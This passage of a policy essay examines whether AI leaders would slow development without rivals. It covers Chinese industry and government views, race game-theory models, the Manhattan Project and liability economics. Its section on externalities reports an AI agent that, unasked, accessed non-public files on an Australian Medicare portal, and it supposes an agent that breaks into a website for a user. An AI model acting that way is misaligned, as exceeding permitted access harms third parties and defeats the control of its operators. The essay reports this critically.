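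However, developers can learn from another company's accident, and the attack on Hugging Face was public. Chinese developers may also have reached Xu's level already. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Stanford's AI Index for a 2.7 percent performance gap between the best American and Chinese models. Qi also quotes JPMorgan analysts who said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had come close to the American frontier. Benchmark scores can hide larger differences in practical ability, but if Chinese models have almost caught up, their makers are unlikely to be too far behind to notice the danger.

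Huawei makes AI chips, so Xu, like Huang, has a commercial interest in developers that keep buying computing power.

### DeepSeek's road to self-improvement

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, set out his plans in a private talk to investors in May 2026, and a transcript spread online in July. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), a summary in a Chinese business newspaper, reports that firms that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine. But *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (虎嗅网, 2026) cautions that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text, and that names and numbers may be wrong because speech-recognition software produced it.

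Liang said DeepSeek works only on the main path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do everything people can do. He described the path as a staircase. Models first learned to reason step by step, and this year they learned to act as agents. Next they must learn continually, as a new employee does over the first months in a job. After that he expects a "singularity", when a model can research and build its own next version, followed by robots as the last step.

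腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, a longer selection from the talk, adds that Liang thinks this singularity will be gradual and perhaps lengthy. He also believes AI will speed up AI research, so progress may no longer be linear. DeepSeek therefore plans recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to limit, as a stage of its work, and Liang looks forward to it because it would make the later stages easier.

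李 and 温 sort the talk into ten themes, none of which is about safety or pace. This is weak evidence of how Liang would answer Amodei, because he spoke four months before the September essay and his listeners wanted to know about their investment. The "restraint" he called a core strategy was about money. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover its equipment costs in ten months, and he said it could charge more. He believes giving up some profit makes the company more likely to achieve AGI.

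The main thing slowing DeepSeek down is a shortage of computing power. Liang estimated that the largest American models have about 800 billion parameters active at a time, while the largest Chinese ones have tens of billions. He said DeepSeek could not train a model of the American size even if it spent all 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) of its new funding. He estimated that China, with a twentieth of America's computing power, was one to two years behind, and he wanted to cut that gap to six or even three months.

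Others in the Chinese industry had made the same complaint in January. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu saw only a slim chance of catching up and blamed American export controls on chips. The controls already slow these companies down, and a coordinated slowdown would slow them further.

Liang said that if the technology stopped advancing, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling access to its existing models, and that this would be enough to support a listed company. He was reassuring investors about the worst case, not considering a pause. Still, if he is right, a pause would be disappointing for DeepSeek but not ruinous, at least as long as its rivals paused too.

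Other Chinese executives have talked more about goals and competition than about pace. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal at the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, and Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, took part in a January summit on new approaches to AGI, described in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Neither event was a response to the calls for a slowdown, which came later. In September, after Amodei's essay, 凤凰网 reported no sign that DeepSeek or Zhipu was slowing down.

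### The Foreign Ministry's reply

At a regular press conference on 14 September, a journalist asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about Amodei's essay. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. He called on all parties to work together on AI. In the quoted remarks, he did not say whether AI should develop more slowly.

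Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" and that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also wanted the United States to stop smuggling and to prevent Chinese companies from using data centers abroad. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described the difficulty for Beijing in an interview with the Associated Press. If the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

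Some accounts make the ministry's reply sound harsher than it was. Faisal writes that the ministry dismissed the proposals as an attempt to preserve American technological supremacy. Others did say this, including Global Times, a state newspaper, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Stan also quotes the Commerce Ministry as calling the essay further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. But the Associated Press connects similar remarks by the Commerce Ministry with a separate dispute about distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a stronger one, so it is unclear whether the Commerce Ministry was answering Amodei.

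Chinese officials acknowledge that AI carries risks. The same weekend, the minister of state security published an essay on six main ones, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). China has no comprehensive AI law yet, but it has rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and the government said in May that it was speeding up work on a general law. It has also updated its framework for AI risks (The News International, 2026, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*).

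Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the newspaper that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability". On this view, Beijing objects mainly to foreigners setting the limits. President Xi Jinping has urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI, and he gave the keynote at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls the conference a crucial chance for Beijing to promote its own model of global AI development.

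### A slowdown that keeps the leader ahead

Chinese commentators often argue that the real purpose of a slowdown is to protect the American lead. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the technology analyst Zhang Xiaorong says the leading companies want to turn a short-term advantage into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, adds that established companies can afford audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers can. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Qi that no company would slow down because each wanted only the others to do so, but Anthropic's six-week delay counts against that prediction.

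These critics can cite a condition that Amodei states openly. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (观察者网, 2026) points out that he wrote that a global slowdown should, in the near term, preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, because China might promise to slow down and then not do it.

A slowdown's design affects how much it favors the leading company. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and both agree to work at half speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but the Chinese company now needs twelve months to reach the American company's current level.

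A fixed threshold like the one OpenAI proposes has the opposite effect. The American company reaches it first and must wait until it can show that its safeguards are adequate. Meanwhile the Chinese company continues at full speed and may catch up before the American company is allowed to proceed. China therefore has a good reason to refuse a proportional slowdown, especially one combined with chip controls, but less reason to refuse a common threshold. If Chinese leaders shared Amodei's estimate of the danger, they could reject his terms and propose a threshold of their own.

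### Chinese support for limits

Not all Chinese scientists and executives think development comes first. In 2023 a group of AI experts from mainland China and Hong Kong supported the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause and warned that progress was "too fast", according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*.

Zhang Hongjiang, a former chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has argued that every AI model should have to pass a safety certification before release. In a discussion translated by ChinaTalk, he recalled hearing that 95 percent of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes to safety. He suggested that AI developers should spend at least 10 or 15 percent, because their technology might also lead to human extinction. Zhang led a prominent state-backed laboratory, as Gao does, so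 the job alone does not explain Gao's position.

Xue Lan's caution in Hong Kong also had some institutional support. He belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, along with Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The association's leaders say the government supports it, a claim the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds credible, though it describes the exact relationship as unclear. The association gives people who worry about frontier AI a recognized platform, but not the power to stop a training run.

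At least one commercial developer, Zhipu, has promised to stop in some circumstances. It was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to define what levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The promise does not depend on what rivals do, but it is voluntary and each company defines its own levels, so a company can keep it without ever slowing down.

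At the Hong Kong forum, the panelists thought China and the United States could cooperate. After Xi and Trump met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of incidents. Gong wanted them to start using it by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which ones a government must report. Progress seems slow. The officials expected to follow up apparently did not meet about it at the Apec summit in Shenzhen in November. Gao also favored cooperation, partly because he thought it would speed up AI.

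### What a targeted measure gives up

Targeted safety measures of the kind Gao prefers also reduce a model's capabilities. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from a new model's training, and the model scores 80 percent on a hacking test instead of 90. If the developer's previous model scored 40 percent, the measure removes 10 of the 50 points the new model would have gained, or a fifth of the improvement.

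The developer can do this without its rivals' agreement. But most of the danger remains, because the new model is still far better at hacking than the previous one. The measure is also not a slowdown, because the developer weakens one of the model's abilities and still releases it.

Removing material from training makes most sense for open-weight models such as Kimi K3 from Moonshot, the company that Yang Zhilin founded and runs, according to Combs (2026) in *Who is Zhilin Yang?*. With the material removed, someone who strips out the model's refusals gets less knowledge from it. A determined attacker can still train the missing material back in, but that takes data, skill and computing power.

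### If the American companies disappeared

Nobody at the Hong Kong forum discussed a world without American competitors, and neither did Xu or Liang, so we can only infer what they would do in one. The suspicion that a slowdown protects the American lead would no longer apply, and neither would Xu's main reason for haste, because Chinese developers would have nobody to catch up with. He would presumably still want them to build models strong enough to reveal the risks, and by his own account they should then become more cautious.

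The idea that China needs AI rests on two reasons: avoiding dependence on American technology, and gaining economic growth and cheap services. If American technology were gone, the first would no longer be a reason to hurry, but delay would hold back growth and cheap services as much as before. Gao's preference for narrow restrictions does not depend on rivals either. Liang says DeepSeek pursues AGI for its own sake and because it is useful to people, though his goal of trailing by only a few months makes sense only while someone is ahead.

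Even then, Chinese developers would compete with one another. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, described this kind of pressure in a 13 September blog post, which Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes low-level code that makes models run efficiently, and expects AI to match his work within a year. He wrote that if he held up the training of DeepSeek's models, other companies' models would develop anyway and end his career in the same way, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI, but if they disappeared, he would have the same problem as long as several Chinese companies remained.

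Liang expects the number of Chinese companies training large general models to fall. He told investors that there are too many, which scatters scarce resources, and that two big companies and two small ones would probably be enough. He added that three or four competitors could still fight a price war. DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, according to 虎嗅网's summary, while Liang thought that matching the largest American models would take 50,000 of the newer and more powerful GB300s. Pooling chips would reduce the pressure to race, but it might also speed up development by letting companies train models that none of them can train now.

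If only one Chinese developer remained, its pace would probably depend more on the government than on its founder. The state could order it to stop without asking any competitor to do the same. But a government that counts threats to its rule among the main risks of AI might not stop the systems that worry Amodei. It might hold back a model that spread forbidden political ideas, and speed up one that was dangerous in other ways but useful to the economy or the army.

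## Would a leader without rivals slow down? A model and a historical case

A company or government with no rivals would still have to choose how fast to develop AI. The best-known mathematical model of an AI race implies that a leader without rivals would take every precaution, but only because the model leaves out every reason to hurry except competition.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

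Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. In equilibrium, when no team can gain by changing its choice alone, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε* for nothing. Setting the gain equal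 to this loss of *ε*/*n* gives

*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or complete safety if the result is more than 1. An extra team lowers *s* because each team is then less likely to win anyway and has less to lose by gambling. More enmity also lowers it. A high *µ* raises it, because differences in skill then decide the race and skimping on safety gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster when *µ* = 1, calculated from their formulas.

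| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks that it wouldn't have without that knowledge. This is a problem for plans to make laboratories more open, at least if they would reveal how capable each laboratory is as well as how carefully it works.

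Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. If *µ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can win only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The second team therefore has no reason to compete if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety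 level of 0.3. If enmity falls to 0.3, it can be completely safe.

These formulas apply to two or more teams. A lone team wins whatever it does, so its expected payoff is *s*, and it does best by choosing complete safety. Several teams with no enmity would also choose complete safety. *Racing to the Precipice* recommends encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model with a promise by the winner to share its profits, which would make losing less bad.

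The lone team is careful because the only downside of precautions in this model is a lower chance of beating rivals. A success that comes five years late is still worth 1, so the model counts the ground a team loses to rivals through delay but not the loss from getting the benefits later, which even a company without competitors would face.

### Models in which safety has its own price

Later models include such a price. In *To regulate or not* (2019), companies earn money from their products every round of the race and divide a fixed market in proportion to their speed. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game, in which each safe company also pays a fixed cost every round, whatever its rivals do.

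Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, safety costs 1, and an unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Against a safe rival, a safe company earns 1, which is half the market minus the cost of safety, while an unsafe company earns 2.4, or 60 percent of the market. Against an unsafe rival, a safe company earns 0.6 and an unsafe one earns 2. In both cases, a company gains 1.4 by skimping on safety. A company with no rival gets the whole market either way but still saves 1 by skimping, so removing the rival reduces the gain from skimping by less than a third.

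*To regulate or not* also includes the chance that customers find out a company has been unsafe and stop using its products. With the numbers above, a lone company would choose safety if that chance were more than one in four.

People who play such games seem to respond to rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first, but it built up a private risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers found that unsafe choices came from fear of falling behind, the opponent's behavior and early momentum, as well as a taste for risk. That supports what the leaders say about race pressure. But every participant had an opponent, so the experiment cannot show how much unsafe development would remain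 without one.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a darker conclusion about races, because a disaster would hurt every competitor, whoever caused it. In a simplified version, suppose a rival is about to launch a system with a 20 percent chance of disaster, and your own system is equally risky. Success is worth 10 to whoever launches first and nothing to the other, and a disaster costs each side 100. If you launch first, you can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If you let the rival go first, you can expect −20. Launching is better by 8, and would be even if the disaster cost 1,000, because you face the same risk of disaster either way.

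Without the rival, launching is worth −12 and waiting is worth 0, so a rational developer waits. Like *Racing to the Precipice*, Tan's model therefore implies that a developer without rivals would be more careful. But in Tan's model, the developer waits because it fears the disaster, and it would launch if the risk were low enough.

A lone company might also launch sooner than other people would want. Tan compares the racers with a social planner who counts both sides' losses. In the simplified version, a lone company that counts only its own loss will launch if the risk is below about 9 percent, while a planner who also counts an equal loss to others will wait until it is below about 5 percent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* makes the related point that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

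The cancellation also depends on the rival going ahead whatever you do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which a country's best choice is to pause once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold, even though it still has a rival. Tan distinguishes his model from a similar one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. Tan assumes a race already under way and a rival who is accelerating by default. AI companies are already racing, but they also watch one another closely, and leaders who call for joint limits evidently think their rivals' behavior can still change.

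### Three leaders: an illustration

A small example shows which kinds of leader would slow down if their rivals disappeared. All the numbers are invented. A good future is worth 100. If a leader launches a powerful AI now, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that destroys all of that value. Waiting a year halves *p*, but the delay itself costs *d*. A leader without rivals should wait if

100 × *p*/2 > *d*.

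If there is a 90% chance that a rival will make the delay useless by launching an equally dangerous system in the meantime, the expected gain from waiting is a tenth of what it would be without the rival.

| | Leader A | Leader B | Leader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe, *p* | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Cost of a year's delay, *d* | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Gain from waiting, no rival | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
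| Choice with no rival | wait | launch | launch |
| Gain from waiting, with a rival | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Choice with a rival | launch | launch | launch |

While the rival exists, all three leaders launch, so an outsider who sees only their actions cannot tell them apart. If the rival is removed, only A delays. B still launches because B sees too little danger to justify a delay, and C does because C thinks a delay would lose too much.

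A probability of 10 percent is in line with many researchers' estimates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites data on more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a permanent loss of human control. The values of *d* are harder to check.

Even A waits only three years, then launches with a risk of 1.25 percent. The second year of delay gains 2.5 and the third gains 1.25, but a fourth would gain only about 0.6, which is less than it would lose. Someone who thought a 1.25 percent risk intolerable would need a way to stop A, whether or not A had rivals.

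A would wait even with rivals, as long as the chance that at least one of them makes the delay useless is below 80 percent. If each rival independently has a 50 percent chance of doing so, A would wait with one or two rivals but not with three. An agreement that made rivals less likely to launch could have the same effect as removing one.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a year of delay halves the risk. If it instead removes a share *f* of the risk, A waits when *f* is more than 10 percent, and C when it is more than 60 percent. B never waits, because even removing the whole risk would gain only 0.1. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models two reasons why *f* may be higher for a later pause. Safety research may be more productive on stronger models, as Amodei also thinks, and what researchers learn may lose value as capabilities advance. In one of the paper's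 cases, only half the knowledge remains useful after each unit of progress. But a developer that delays its pause until research conditions improve runs the earlier risks without the protection an earlier pause would have given.

The result also depends on who is harmed by delay. In the table, A loses the full *d* even if the rival launches, which is right for lost revenue. If *d* instead stood for patients who die waiting for a cure, the rival's launch would bring them the cure on time, and the expected loss would also fall to a tenth. A would then compare a gain of 0.5 with a loss of 0.1 and wait despite the rival. C would still launch, because its loss of 0.6 would exceed the gain of 0.5. So a rival keeps A from waiting only if A has something of its own to lose, such as customers, or thinks it would be bad for the rival to get there first. Amodei has given both reasons.

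### Matching the leaders to the letters

Hassabis, who thought he would support a pause if everyone else joined it, fits A best. Amodei and Altman also say that having rivals makes slowing down alone a disadvantage. But both stress how much good AI could do, which raises *d*, and Amodei's plan would keep progress fast. If he thinks waiting would give up enough of that good, he is closer to C than his calls for a slower pace suggest, though the difference wouldn't show while he has rivals.

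Amodei's change of mind about slowing down is easier to fit into the model, because it was partly a change in *f*. He put *f* close to zero for 2023, and when *f* is very low, A launches even without a rival.

LeCun is B, since he sees no danger worth waiting for. Andreessen talks like C when he counts the deaths that delay would cause, but he puts the risk of extinction near zero, so he is B too. The same is largely true of Barnett. The clearest C is the blogger wolajacy, who grants a moderate risk of extinction but would rather take it than risk never getting superintelligence. Verdon and Sutton do not fit any letter well, because they might not count AI replacing humanity as losing the whole 100.

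Huang is closest to B, because if companies fix their products before release, as he advises, a general slowdown would have little risk left to remove. Zuckerberg's theory of competing systems does not fit the example, because it implies that removing the rival would raise *p* and that waiting would not lower it again.

Huawei's Xu Zhijun thinks Chinese developers cannot yet judge *p*, and Gao Wen in effect uses a different *p* for each kind of system, so a single number cannot represent either man's view.

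### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, because they feared that Hitler would get one first. But Germany decided in 1942 against a full-scale effort to build a bomb, and *Are you really in a race?* argues that the United States and Britain were never in the desperate race they imagined. When the scientists who had named Germany as their reason learned that the race was not close, they had a chance to act like Leader A.

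Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was one of them. He began work on the bomb in Liverpool in 1939 and moved in January 1944 to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed it. He saw an Allied bomb purely as a deterrent. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies.

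In October 1944, James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Joseph Rotblat about intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. Written proof followed in November, when Allied troops took Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* records that Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Alsos mission investigating German nuclear research, later called the papers found there "irrefutable documentary evidence". Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

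Holdren writes in the obituary *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, which removed any reason to fear a German bomb, but the laboratory carried on and tested its first bomb on 16 July.

Rotblat later listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all three groups to be scientists with a social conscience, and he thought they were a minority. He believed most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

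Robert Wilson, who headed the laboratory's research division, remembered another reason for continuing. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, he describes calling a meeting in early 1945 to discuss why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that the security officers would not like it, but came and dominated the discussion. Oppenheimer argued that the delegates to the United Nations' founding conference, which would open in San Francisco on 25 April, should not plan the peace without knowing that such a weapon was possible. The roughly twenty people present agreed that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it. The work continued even after this reason had also expired, since the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, almost three weeks before the test.

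By November, Oppenheimer was defending the bomb on more general grounds. According to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, he presented the bomb as inevitable and stressed that scientists must expand people's understanding and control of nature. The museum also says that Richard Feynman, who led a group at Los Alamos, came to regret not reconsidering his work after Germany's defeat.

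Some of these reasons fit the example. Rotblat behaved like A. Those who thought of soldiers dying in the Pacific behaved like C, because each month of delay seemed to mean more deaths. Waiting also frustrates a scientist's curiosity and ambition, but that loss falls only on the scientist. Groves had moved on to another rival, as a leader who loses one competitor often can.

The project also had great momentum. Ord (2022) calculates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on it in the last three years as in the three before, and that it employed a thousandth of the population at its peak. He also notes that its managers worked to a strict timetable because they wanted the bombs ready before the war ended, so the approach of victory gave them a reason to hurry.

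Secrecy made it harder for doubts to spread. Before Rotblat left, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was worry about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues could not weigh his real reason against their own reasons for staying. Most of them also did not know what he knew. The historian Martin Sherwin told him in the interview that Los Alamos did not hear of the Alsos findings until much later. The scientists' motives are therefore easier to judge from the ten weeks after the German surrender than from the months before it.

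The comparison with AI has other limits. Ord points out that the bomb was a weapon built during a total war, by national programs rather than companies. The war with Japan gave the scientists a strong reason to continue, which an AI developer without rivals would not have. Leader A waits to make a system safer before launching it, but the main danger of the bomb came from its intended use, and another year of research would not have reduced that danger. Rotblat and Wilson also gave their accounts about 40 years later, long after both had turned against such work.

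Most important, the scientists could leave but could not stop the project. Rotblat wrote that nobody would have expected Groves to close it when Germany was defeated. The head of an AI company can order a pause, so the case is better evidence about a developer's staff than about its leader. Researchers who say they build AI only because somebody worse would otherwise build it first may well stay if that rival disappears, for other reasons they have not yet had to state.

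## Do customers, courts and accidents make each company careful enough?

In the example of the three leaders, each counts the whole loss from a catastrophe as their own. A company focused on its balance sheet counts only its own losses, which may be far smaller. Zuckerberg's case for letting each laboratory set its own pace assumes that the company's loss is close to the total, because customers abandon a careless company and courts make it pay damages. If he is right, even a leader who cared only about profit would hold back a dangerous system.

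### Harm to people who are not customers

When a cost falls on people outside a transaction, economists call it an externality. The usual example is a factory whose customers get cheap goods while its neighbors breathe the smoke.

An AI agent can do something similar. Suppose a user wants some figures that a website's owner won't release. A careful agent reports that it couldn't get them, while a careless one breaks into the site and takes them for the user, and the owner spends $30 on repairs. If both agents cost the same, but the careful one is worth $8 to the user and the careless one $10, the user will choose the careless one. The company that made the careful agent loses a sale, and the site's owner loses $30 so that the user can gain $2. But the same user would quickly drop an agent that deleted the user's own files.

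A real case in Australia came close to this. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research team had used an agent to look into public spending on medicines. The agent tried several ways to get information from a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and reached files that were not public. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who said the information was not behind a very high fence but "this AI agent scaled the fence", and nobody had asked it to. The government found no sign that the agent had seen personal information. Whoever set the task had no obvious reason to complain about the result, but the Australian government had to close the portal and move the data.

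Zuckerberg could answer that customers do care about strangers, if only out of self-interest. A bank whose agent broke into a supplier's computers might face a lawsuit, so it would pay extra for one that wouldn't. This pressure is real, and probably strong among large businesses. But it depends on the supplier being able to trace the break-in and sue the bank, so the argument is about liability. It also doesn't apply to a model still in testing.

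### What the threat of a lawsuit leaves out

In principle, a company liable for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The economist Steven Shavell showed in a 1986 article that this fails when the harm is greater than the company can pay. He called this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment is worth little against a defendant who can't pay it.

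Suppose a company is worth $50 billion, and its next system has a 2 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $1 billion would halve that chance. On average it would prevent $5 billion of harm, so it is well worth taking. But the company can't lose more than the $50 billion it has, so the precaution saves it only 1 percent of that, or half a billion, and it does better to skip it. More generally, let *r* be the reduction in the probability of an accident, *c* the cost of the precaution, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets. The precaution is worth taking when *rH* > *c*, but the company will take it only when

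*r* × min(*H*, *A*) > *c*.

Here the company would act only if it had more than $100 billion to lose. If humans went extinct, there would be no court and nobody to sue.

Most accidents would not cause more damage than the company responsible could pay for. OpenAI's governance framework treats a risk as systemic if one incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A company the size of Meta could pay for many accidents at the lower end of that range. Liability deters too little when the harm is catastrophic, which is the kind of harm that supporters of a slowdown fear most. It also deters too little when the developer has few assets, such as a startup that might release a dangerous open-weight model.

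The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. Suppose the law made the company in the example insure itself for the full $500 billion. A fair premium would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so spending $1 billion on the precaution would save the company money. In the United States, the Price–Anderson Act takes a similar approach to nuclear power. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and also contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. But the act caps what the industry has to pay, so the public still bears the risk of the worst accidents.

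AI would be harder to insure. Insurers would have to tell careful developers from careless ones, because if everyone paid the same premium, an insured company would have even less reason to take care. They would have few past accidents to calculate the odds from, and an insurer that suddenly owed $500 billion might itself be unable to pay. Even partial cover would still give somebody outside the company a financial reason to inspect its work, whether or not the company had rivals.

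Whether liability slows a company down depends partly on the legal standard. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Suppose a training run carried out with all reasonable care would earn the company $60 million but still has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, or $100 million on average. The company would go ahead under negligence, because it would owe nothing, but would cancel the run under strict liability. Shavell made the general point in 1980 that a negligence rule makes people more careful in what they do but gives them no reason to do less of it, and a slowdown consists largely of doing less.

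Huang relies on existing product liability law, which in the United States mixes negligence with strict liability. This law generally applies to products a company has put on the market, so it would do little about an accident during an internal test. Other parts of the law might cover such an accident, but victims would often have to prove negligence.

OpenAI seems to doubt that present incentives are strong enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "government interventions that shift incentives" as part of pacing frontier AI development.

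### Meta's settlement with the states

Even a company that can easily pay may not pay for years. In 2023 a group of US states sued Meta, alleging among other things that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children and teenagers. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the trial began on 18 August 2026, and eight days later the two sides announced a settlement, which still needed a court's approval. Scientific American reports that Meta denied all wrongdoing.

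Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Together these make up the widely quoted total of $18 billion. But the larger agreement firmly commits Meta to $12.19 billion over ten years, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). That is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

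Newsday notes that Meta's shares rose about 1 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have feared something worse, so the rise doesn't show that the settlement was painless. FBC News reports that four of the states had looked likely to seek nearly $200 billion in penalties. Florida's attorney general, who stayed out of the deal, called the sum "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

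Delay and uncertainty weaken the deterrent effect of lawsuits. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, and the company thinks there is an even chance that a court would make it pay for that harm five years later. If the company discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, it counts the harm as 10 × 0.5 / 1.1⁵, or about $3.1 billion. It would then reject a $4 billion precaution, even one that was certain to prevent the accident.

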